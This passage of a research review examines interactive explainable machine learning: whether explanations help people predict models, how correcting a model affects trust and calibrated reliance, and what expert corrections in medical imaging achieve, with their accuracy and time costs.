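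The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of this may come from considering the same question twice, but when confidence rises more than accuracy, it can lead people to rely on a model too much.

The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, and helped much less when the alteration changed a condition the explanation didn't mention. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

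Hong and Roth also used other language models to make the predictions. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15. These gains are weak evidence about people, because on the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as they did only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

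A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared several kinds of explanation for three small open models that answer questions about a text. A language model made all the predictions. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications written afterwards added only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer added 10 to 17, but naming single words hardly helped.

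Yet Llama 3's reasoning also helped to predict other models, improving predictions of them by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3 itself. Much of the gain must therefore have come from information about the text, which would help predict any competent reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the further problem that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanation altogether.

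Hong and Roth did not allow follow-up questions in either of their studies, and they acknowledge that real users have conversations over several turns. Mindlin and colleagues tested understanding after a conversation of several turns, but with prepared questions about an income model. Their result may not apply to a language model that explains itself, because the model's later answers may be no more faithful than its first.

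### When a new explanation overturns an old one

Asking more questions can also leave people with explanations that seem to contradict each other. *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) analyses this problem with a branch of logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

Suppose a model predicts which used cars will sell within a month. It predicts that a car priced at 8,000 will sell, and the explanation given is that cars under 10,000 sell. A dealer infers that a car priced at 4,000 will sell too. But that car has been driven 250,000 kilometres, and the model predicts that it won't sell. The explanation for this prediction is that cars under 5,000 with more than 200,000 kilometres don't sell.

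If both explanations are strict rules, they contradict each other, and the dealer may lose confidence in the system. If the more specific rule takes priority, the second explanation is an exception to the first, as in ripple-down rules. The dealer's inference was reasonable but open to revision.

Paulino-Passos and Toni write E₁, …, Eₙ ⊨ (x, y) when a series of explanations commits the model to output y for input x. The relation is non-monotonic if adding another explanation can remove such a commitment:

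E₁, …, Eₙ ⊨ (x, y), but E₁, …, Eₙ, Eₙ₊₁ ⊭ (x, y)

Here E₁ alone commits the model to a sale for the cheap car, and E₁ and E₂ together do not.

They also discuss a property called cautious monotonicity: if the model does what a person expected in a new case, the explanation for that case shouldn't overturn the person's other expectations. Suppose instead that the model had predicted a sale for the 4,000 car, as the dealer expected, but with the explanation that cars under 5,000 sell only if they have driven more than 200,000 kilometres (perhaps because buyers distrust a bargain). The dealer would have been right about this car but would now have to change their prediction for a cheap car with low mileage. This seems more confusing than learning about an exception after an unexpected prediction. Paulino-Passos and Toni leave open which explanation methods have the property and how much it matters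 to users.

Their analysis assumes that the classifier stays the same. In an interactive explanation loop, a lasting update can make an old explanation false, and giving priority to the more specific rule may then mislead people. Suppose the dealer objects that high mileage is no reason to expect a car not to sell, and the developers retrain the model. It now predicts that every car under 10,000 will sell, and explains its next prediction with that rule. Unless the dealer knows that the update cancelled the old rule about mileage, they may still treat it as an exception and wrongly predict that the 4,000 car won't sell.

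A case-level update is less of a problem because the old explanations still describe how the model will treat other cases. After a lasting update, the system could withdraw the explanations that no longer hold, or explain some earlier cases again. EluciDebug's arrows and grey backgrounds did part of this by marking what each correction had changed, but Kulesza and colleagues didn't test whether these signals were enough. Their written test was about a new classifier for swimming and tennis, so it couldn't show whether participants still held beliefs about the hockey classifier that their own corrections had made false.

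## Does being able to correct a model make people trust it?

There are good reasons to expect that people would trust a model more if they could correct it. People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported three studies in which participants had an incentive to forecast accurately and chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. Participants chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only within tight limits, and their forecasts were better as a result.

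*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites two psychological studies from the 1990s that found something similar in human groups. In one, team members trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input, and were more confident that the team had made the right decision. Trust fell when people gave input and others ignored it.

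Neither finding is quite about correcting a model. Adjusting a forecast doesn't change the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues measured reliance rather than trust, and reliance can rise without trust. Someone might choose an adjustable algorithm because they don't trust it and want to be able to overrule it.

### Correcting a face detector

Honeycutt and colleagues tested the idea with 153 people, who reviewed 90 pictures in three rounds. The researchers drew boxes around faces by hand, with mistakes in 18 pictures, and presented the boxes as the output of an AI system.

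One group corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and added a 45-second pause between rounds for the supposed update. The other group only marked each picture as right or wrong and believed the answers would go to the researchers. In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent for some people, fell from 90 to 70 for some, and stayed at 80 for others.

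People who made corrections trusted the system less than people who made none, whether or not it improved. The researchers had expected corrections to raise trust if the system improved and to lower it otherwise. The effect size η², roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the difference between groups, was 0.049 for trust and 0.035 for estimated accuracy. The trust effect corresponds to a little under half a standard deviation. People noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, so a failure to see the improvement doesn't explain the lower trust.

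Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have remembered the model's mistakes better because correcting them took work, while pictures the model got right needed only a glance. People may also have resented the extra effort.

However, the group that made corrections was also the only one that believed the system was learning. The same researchers separated these factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. They kept the accuracy at 80 percent and added two groups, one that corrected boxes without expecting the system to update and one that only marked pictures but did expect an update. The four groups included 107 people in total, and two of the groups came from the 2020 data.

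Believing that the system was updating made no significant difference to any of the study's measures. This was a fairly weak test, because the people who were supposed to believe it agreed only slightly that the system used their feedback correctly (4.7 out of 7 on average).

The researchers state in their abstract that correcting lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was statistically significant in this experiment. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse (η² = 0.037). This experiment neither confirms nor refutes the 2020 result. If the true effect on trust is as large as it was then, an experiment with 107 people would fail to detect it about one time in three. The two experiments are also not independent, because of the reused data.

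### Correcting keywords instead of boxes

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used a real text classifier that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. It listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. To give people something to correct, the researchers reversed its weights for three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence of history.

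Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier was right 80 percent of the time. One group believed it was only checking the system's quality. A second corrected wrong labels, and a third both corrected wrong labels and rewrote the list of keywords. The last two groups believed the classifier was learning from them, but it was not.

The first experiment had 144 online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. The second had 94 students from a computer science department and varied the order of the rounds. The table shows both experiments' results alongside those for faces. The last column describes how people's estimates of the system's accuracy changed between rounds.

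| Experiment | People | Effect of correcting on trust | Effect of correcting on estimated accuracy | Estimates over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower (η² = 0.049) | Lower (η² = 0.035) | Depended on the version shown |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Fell (η² = 0.022) |
| Texts, fixed order | 144 | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Rose (η² = 0.166) |
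| Texts, varied order | 94 | Not significant (p = 0.23) | Not significant (p = 0.42) | Rose (η² = 0.045) |

In the last three experiments, people thought the model's accuracy was changing when it was constant. With texts, they thought so whether or not they had given feedback. The increase in perceived accuracy was smaller when the order of the passages varied, so some of the original increase may have come from the particular passages in the later rounds.

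### Does it matter whether the correction is a matter of opinion?

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how objective the corrections were. A region of a picture either contains a face or it doesn't, so drawing a box corrects an obvious error. People can reasonably disagree about the five most relevant words in a passage, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. The researchers point out that most studies in which control raised satisfaction concerned preferences. For example, users of a citation recommender found the same recommendations more relevant when they could adjust its settings.

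The explanation is plausible, but the contrast it is meant to explain is small, because the 2026 experiment with faces found no significant effect on trust either. The tasks were also tested in separate experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly.

The text task also had objective errors, since whether a passage comes from a history textbook is a matter of fact. The two groups that corrected the nine wrong labels did not trust the system significantly less than the third group did. Some of the keywords were plainly wrong too, such as "hardware" as a sign of history.

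Other differences between the tasks could have produced the same results:

- Correcting boxes took work only when the system was wrong. People could rewrite keywords for any passage, including those the system had classified correctly, so the work drew less attention to its mistakes.
- All the groups in the text task rated the relevance of the keywords, so even those who corrected nothing had to think about the system's reasons.
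- A list of keywords is an explanation, whereas a box around a face is part of the answer. The researchers raise this possibility themselves.
- There were 18 mistakes to correct in the pictures and only 9 in the texts.

The first of these seems especially likely to matter, because it follows from the researchers' explanation of why correcting boxes lowered trust. A better test would use one task and ask some people to delete clearly wrong keywords and others to choose the keywords they prefer.

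### Feedback with and without an explanation

An earlier study, *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), suggests that keyword corrections can sometimes do harm. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked participants to imagine sorting their boss's email with a classifier that separated messages about hockey from those about baseball. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. In both halves, some participants gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label, and some named three words that the classifier should use.

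The first experiment had 178 participants and a weak classifier that got 5 of the 20 messages wrong. The second had 180 participants and a stronger classifier that got 2 wrong. Neither classifier changed while people were using it, but participants who gave feedback were told to expect an update afterwards.

With the weak classifier, both kinds of feedback raised trust and explanations lowered it, so trust was lowest when people saw an explanation but could not give feedback. Yet people who supplied keywords rated the classifier as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, which is similar to the result with the face detector.

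These results are easier to reconcile because the studies asked different questions. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the classifier to sort their boss's email, which is a question about future use. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system "performs reliably", which is about what people had just seen. Someone who has spent twenty minutes correcting a classifier may think poorly of it now but expect it to do well after the update.

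That expectation was reasonable for people who gave feedback. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback after the study, the weak classifier's average accuracy rose from 76.5 percent to 83.6 percent with labels and 86.2 percent with keywords. But 53 percent of those who had given no feedback on the weak classifier, and so had no reason to expect improvement, also predicted that it would now correctly label a message it had previously got wrong. Some explained their prediction by saying that such systems learn from their own mistakes.

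With the strong classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on trust alone, but the effect of one depended on the other. People who had to name keywords without seeing the classifier's keywords trusted it less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback if they don't know why the system needs it or what would help. They recommend offering explanations and feedback together.

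In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), Ghai, Liao and colleagues had people label examples that the model had selected, while showing them its prediction and the reasons for it. They report that the explanations helped people calibrate their trust in the model and give feedback beyond labels. But the explanations also took more mental effort and could anchor people's judgment, moving their answers towards the model's. Anchoring is a particular risk in an explanation loop because when a person accepts a wrong prediction, the mistake goes back to the model as training data.

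### Conversation and reliance on wrong advice

More recent work has measured whether people follow bad advice, as well as what they say about trust. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. The AI was right in 70 percent of cases.

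One group saw only the AI's recommendation. The other groups could also explore explanations, such as which features mattered most or what the AI would recommend if the applicant's income were different. Each used a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that referred to the features participants had considered important, or a free conversation with an assistant based on GPT-4. Participants could question the AI but not correct it.

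| Explanations | Final decisions correct (%) | Agreed with the AI (%) | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer (%) | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 74 | 35 | 57 |
| Dashboard | 65 | 86 | 50 | 29 |
| Scripted chat | 67 | 89 | 60 | 23 |
| Scripted chat about own criteria | 64 | 85 | 52 | 26 |
| Language-model chat | 63 | 89 | 48 | 11 |

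All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The language model had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's. The percentages are rough because each person received only three wrong recommendations. Only the scripted chat made people significantly more likely to adopt correct advice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

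The accuracy and agreement figures also show which advice people rejected. Out of seven right and three wrong recommendations, people without explanations rejected an average of about 1.7 right and 0.9 wrong ones, while people with the language-model chat rejected about 0.9 right and 0.2 wrong ones. The chat users accepted more advice of both kinds but were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

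He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands something better than one does. People who reported more understanding and trust tended to rely on the AI too much, but this correlation doesn't show that the illusion caused the overreliance. A fluent conversation may also make an explanation more convincing without making it clearer. The language-model group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people without explanations, but was the worst at identifying the features that mattered most to the AI.

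The abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with the chat than with the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the chat had no established benefit to offset the increase in overreliance. Chat did improve understanding in the earlier study by Mindlin and colleagues, but that study tested whether people could predict a model's behavior, not whether they could avoid following its mistakes.

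People who can correct a model might be more alert to bad advice, since corrections draw attention to errors. The experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues didn't test this, because participants judged a system's output but didn't have to decide whether to act on it. A study by He and colleagues measured such decisions, but its participants couldn't correct the AI.

### How much trust is the right amount?

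If correcting a model lowers trust, that isn't necessarily bad. Trust is useful when it matches how often the model is right, which researchers call calibrated trust. Suppose a model is right in 80 percent of cases, a person working alone is right in 70 percent, and correcting the model lowers the person's estimate of its accuracy by 15 points.

- If the estimate falls from 95 to 80 percent, the person's trust is now accurate. They will still use the model but will check its answers more carefully.
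- If it falls from 80 to 65 percent, they now believe that they do better alone. If they stop using the model, their accuracy drops from 80 to 70 percent.

The second kind of mistake can be dangerous. Honeycutt and colleagues mention train operators who distrusted automated alarms and switched them off, and accidents increased. Dietvorst and colleagues studied a milder form of the same problem. Their algorithm could outperform the participants, so the increase in reliance was an improvement.

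In the 2020 experiment with faces, people who corrected the system saw the same mistakes as people who didn't. Making corrections gave them no new evidence that the system was inaccurate, so it could not justify a lower estimate of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that the people who made corrections underestimated the system's accuracy. Trust ratings are harder to judge, because no score on a seven-point scale corresponds to being right 80 percent of the time.

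A model's past accuracy isn't always the right standard for trust, though, because the model may have relied on a confound. The students in Teso and Kersting's study were right to lose confidence in a model whose explanations showed the wrong rule. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, explanations may have helped in a similar way by showing that the weak classifier relied on poorly chosen words. People did at least trust the weak classifier less than the strong one, with average ratings of 4.1 and 5.1 out of 7.

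A correction gives people reason to trust a model more only to the extent that it improves the model. None of the systems in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues or Smith-Renner and colleagues learned while people were using them. The researchers designed them this way because when a system learns, it is hard to tell whether people are responding to having corrected it or to its better performance. But it also means that participants who were disappointed that their corrections didn't help were judging the system correctly.

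Trust can also be right on average and still be of little use. In the loan study, someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70 percent of the time, better than the average in any of the five groups. To do better than the AI, people had to identify the three wrong recommendations. Trusting the model more or less overall doesn't help with that, because people need to know which cases it is likely to get wrong.

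## Do models improve when the corrections come from real people?

Many experiments pair either real people with a model that doesn't learn or simulated users with a model that does. Teso and Kersting ran one of each kind in the same paper. Neither kind shows what happens when a fallible person corrects a model that learns.

A few studies combine real people with a model that changes in response to their corrections. In *IMIL* (Rao, Fisher and colleagues, 2024), three radiology residents corrected a neural network for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The table compares this study with four others.

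| Study | Task | Who corrected the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues, 2015 | Sorting email | 40 people, by editing words and labelling | 37 people who only labelled, also for 30 minutes | F1 0.85 against 0.77 with the classifier's selected words, 0.87 against 0.94 with all words in the labelled messages |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2020 | Sorting email (weak classifier) | People who named keywords | People who corrected labels | 86.2% correct with keywords, 83.6% with labels, 76.5% before |
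| Ferguson and colleagues, 2021 | Detecting aircraft | People who chose one feature to count against a match | The detector without the change | F1 changed by 0.006 on average |
| Rao and colleagues, 2024 | Tuberculosis in X-rays | 3 radiology residents | The same network without corrections | 82.4 to 84.6% correct, against 80.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Income, house prices, heart disease | People who edited a decision tree with CoExplain | People who could only read the tree | 69.9% against 78.9% correct on the original data, 75.7% against 49.5% on the guideline data |

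PEIRS and the chess program also learned from real experts, but PEIRS had no comparison group and the chess players did not respond to the program's own reasons.

Real people can improve a model by correcting its reasons, though the gains are uneven. Only the two email studies had a comparison group that gave labels alone. There, correcting reasons beat labelling clearly on one measure and narrowly on another, but did worse on a third. In the study by Chen and colleagues, whether the model improved depended on whose data it was tested on.

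*Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019) also let users adjust a system's reasoning and applied their feedback to its later decisions. On a measure of how well the explanations worked, these users scored higher than a group without feedback (p < 0.01). Repeated use without giving feedback did not significantly improve understanding. The measure covers users' understanding and satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether the recommendations improved.

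### Three residents with twenty X-rays each

Rao and colleagues trained their network on 530 X-rays, about half of them from patients with tuberculosis. The residents became involved late in the network's training.

1. After 70 of 100 passes through the data, the software picks the 20 training images that the network gets wrong with the most confidence.
2. The resident sees each image with the network's prediction, its confidence, a heat map of the regions it used and the correct diagnosis.
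3. The resident selects the relevant squares on a four-by-four grid.
4. The software blacks out all the other squares and puts the altered image in place of the original for the last 30 passes.

Each resident worked on a separate copy of the network and needed less than half an hour. The table compares the residents' results with those of two automatic ways of altering training images. AUROC is the chance that the network gives a random patient with tuberculosis a higher score than a random person without it.

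| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Corrected by resident 1 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| Corrected by resident 2 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Corrected by resident 3 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| CutOut (blacks out random patches) | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 83.4 | 87.8 |

Corrections from all three residents improved the network, but MixUp did about as well on accuracy and better on AUROC without taking up anyone's time. The gains were also small. The corrected networks got roughly three to six more of the 132 test images right. An accuracy of 80 percent on 132 images has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance could explain gains of this size.

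Even if the gains are real, they may not come from the residents' medical knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues found that one correction method worked almost as well with random masks as with correct ones. The CutOut control only partly rules this out, because CutOut removes patches from images throughout the training set, whereas the residents worked on the 20 hardest images. A closer control would black out random squares in those 20 images.

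The residents also saw only wrong predictions, so they could not catch a right answer given for a wrong reason. They were unusual users, since all three had considerable experience developing AI for radiology. Zhang and colleagues remark that methods for training on people's feedback are mostly aimed at machine-learning practitioners, who already know how to read an explanation.

### Neuroradiologists and Alzheimer's disease

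Hagos (2024), *Human-in-the-Loop Learning Using Model Explanations and its Impact on Neuroradiologists*, a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, is the most ambitious attempt to test such corrections with specialists. The models detect Alzheimer's disease or predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop it. The approach is essentially XIL under another name.

Hagos ran a pilot study with neuroradiologists from several hospitals and reports that the approach improved their perception of the models. Hagos also concludes that such feedback can make a model perform better, but the thesis summary gives no figure for improvement from the neuroradiologists' own corrections. It lists the doctors' perception of individual outputs, their trust and their satisfaction as outcomes, but not whether they diagnosed more patients correctly. The study therefore suggests that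 specialists like working with a model this way.

Other trials do measure doctors' decisions, but with models that explain their answers and don't learn from corrections. In *AD-CARE* (2026), two neurologists and three radiologists each judged 100 cases with and without help from an AI agent for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. Every doctor was more accurate with the agent, by 6 to 11 percentage points. In a study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without.

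Researchers have also collected corrections from clinicians for other purposes. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (Rong, 2022) let radiologists correct a chest X-ray model's explanations and used their feedback to measure trust. The radiologists agreed with the model in only 46.4 percent of cases, so there was much to correct. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists annotated maps of the regions a model had used to detect a muscle disease, to help evaluate its explanations. Corrections like these could also serve as training data, and testing the retrained model would take little extra time from the doctors.

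### How good are people's corrections?

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) measured this in two experiments with 713 people in total (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*). Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a model had found a face. The model was fictitious. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to where they thought the face was.

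In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 pictures each. The box was exactly right in 24 of them, covered a quarter of the correct area in 8 and missed it completely in 8. The table shows how much of the correct area the box covered before and after people reviewed it. The "before" figures follow from the design.

| Original box | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Right (24 pictures) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
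| Wrong or partly wrong (16 pictures) | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| All 40 pictures | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Pesenti and colleagues call the feedback generally satisfactory, which seems fair given the blurred pictures and six-second limit. But people also moved boxes that were already right. After review, boxes that started out right still covered 0.92 of the correct area on easy pictures, but only 0.67 on hard ones. If people treated a better model's boxes the same way, their corrections would make the boxes worse on average once more than about 74 percent were right before review, though people might interfere less with a model that was usually right.

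The experiments mainly tested for order effects, which occur when the sequence of examples changes people's judgment. Everyone in the first experiment saw the same pictures. The share of correct boxes rose from 40 percent in the first half to 80 percent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 for another, and stayed at 60 for a third. The average quality of the corrections was 0.75 or 0.76 in all three groups.

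Pesenti and colleagues found one small effect that they could clearly interpret. On hard pictures where the model's box was wrong, people's final boxes overlapped with it by 0.19 on average if they had seen most of the errors early, and by 0.24 in the other groups. Seeing early mistakes seems to have made people slightly less willing to accept later ones. The groups' ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ.

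In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 pictures, separated by a five-second pause for a pretend model update. In the first session, the model's boxes were right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, and correction quality in it was 0.78 in every group. People who had started with the worst model corrected wrong boxes slightly less well than the others (0.68 against 0.69 and 0.70), and the first session's accuracy had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model. Perhaps people judge a model afresh when they believe it has changed.

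An earlier experiment gave more reason for concern. Pesenti and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw correct outputs first relied on the system too much and made more mistakes themselves, while those who saw errors first underestimated it. But participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the outputs. This may explain the difference, since someone who has to check every box has less chance to get into the habit of accepting them. The newer result is better evidence about people who correct a model one case at a time, but it may not apply to harder reasons, because a box around a face is more like an answer than an argument for one.

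When people give feedback in words, they often don't include a correction. *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability* (2022) examined 100 written explanations that users gave for their ratings of a question-answering system. Most included a general verdict, such as "This directly answers the question". Some also identified useful, irrelevant or missing content, which is much more useful to a developer.

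### What a wrong correction does to a model

The harm from a wrong correction depends on how the correction is used in training. In the skin-lesion example, a dermatologist might mistakenly mark the lesion's colour as irrelevant. The gradient penalty then adds about 0.82λ to the loss for that photograph, which pushes the model to rely less on colour. But using colour still helps the model predict the labels, and correct masks on other photographs don't penalise its use. A few scattered mistakes may therefore do little harm.

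Methods that alter the training images are less protected against such mistakes. Given the same mistake, CAIPI would make several copies of the lesion in random colours, all labelled malignant. In the tuberculosis study, if a resident overlooked the diseased area, the network would train on an X-ray labelled "tuberculosis" that no longer showed any sign of it. Rao and colleagues made this kind of error more likely by telling the residents to prioritise a single region even if several were relevant. They also warn that blacking out parts of too many images could make the training data unlike real X-rays.

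Consistent mistakes are worse than scattered ones. If a dermatologist wrongly believes that an irregular border is irrelevant, every mask they draw will train the model to rely on it less, and none of their other corrections will offset the error.

In Ferguson and colleagues' aircraft test, 38 percent of people's choices were helpful, but the average gain was close to zero. The average unhelpful choice must therefore have done roughly 60 percent as much harm as the average helpful choice did good.

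Developers have several ways to limit the damage:

- They can ask several people and go with the majority. If each person misjudges a region 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10 percent of the time and a majority of five about 6 percent. This takes three or five times as much work, and it doesn't help if all of them share the same mistaken belief. Rao and colleagues themselves ask whether differences between radiologists would spoil a network trained by several of them.
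- They can test each update on held-out cases before accepting it, as Mestha and colleagues did in their controlled experiments. The held-out cases must not contain the confound, however. Teso and Kersting's corrections made their network less accurate on clothing images where the decoy squares gave away the answer, so a developer who had checked only such images would have rejected an excellent correction.
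- They can let either side refuse. A person who can't tell whether a region matters should be able to skip it, and the system can hold back a correction that contradicts a case with a confirmed answer until somebody has looked at both.

In medicine, these checks have to continue after the model goes into use. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, an article for healthcare managers, recommends rechecking a system's reliability as local feedback changes its outputs. It also recommends predetermined change control plans, in which a developer states in advance what may change and how it will test the changes.

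### The price of a reason

Correcting an explanation usually takes longer than giving a label. In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who could only label messages got through 182 on average in 30 minutes, or about one every ten seconds. The residents took up to 90 seconds for each X-ray. At 90 seconds each, 1,000 corrections would take 25 hours, but at six seconds each, as in the face experiments, they would take an hour and 40 minutes.

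Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, point out that the effort of marking a region is also harder to predict because it depends on what the image shows, while labelling takes about the same effort for every image.

A correction that takes three times as long as a label is worth the extra time only if it improves the model more than three times as much. In the experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, each action with the full system improved the classifier 2.1 times as much as an action by the label-only group on one measure and 1.5 times as much on the other. At ten seconds per label, the full system was worth using only if an average action took less than about 21 seconds by the first measure, or 15 seconds by the second.

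Asking only for the more useful kind of correction can save time. Hagos and colleagues used clothing images with decoy squares to compare marks on regions a network should ignore with marks on regions it should use. The marks came from stored annotations.

| Feedback | Accuracy (%) | Overlap of highlighting with the clothing (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 0.27 |
| Regions to use | 85.2 | 0.44 |
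| Regions to ignore | 85.5 | 0.65 |

Marking the regions to ignore worked better on both measures, but neither kind of feedback made the network more accurate. The decoys can't have misled it much, since it already scored 87.7 percent without feedback. Even perfect corrections may not be worth the time if a model has no serious confound to remove. Asking for far fewer corrections would also save time, and *Learning from Exemplary Explanations* (Hagos, 2023) proposes a method that needs just two example images with their explanations.

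A fair comparison of corrections and labels has to give both groups the same amount of time. In the study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, the label-only group reviewed as many messages as the keyword group, but choosing three keywords almost certainly takes longer than confirming a label. Some of the advantage of keywords may therefore have come from the extra work.

The tuberculosis study had no label-only group. The dataset already contained the correct diagnoses, so labelling the same 20 images again would have added nothing. A fairer comparison would ask a second group of radiologists to spend their half hour diagnosing new X-rays. At 30 seconds per image, they would add 60 images to the original 530. The researchers would then test both groups' networks on X-rays from another hospital, where confounds from the first hospital are less likely to help.

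Future studies could also separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of correcting them. The design in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) could be adapted for this. All participants teach a simulated robot by demonstration, but one group sees explanations of what the robot has learned after each round, while the other sees them only after the teaching is over. Adding a third group that could also dispute the explanations would show what disputing them contributes.

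Such a test needs many more than three people. The residents' networks differed in accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points, more than the 2.0-point gap between the least accurate of them and the uncorrected network.
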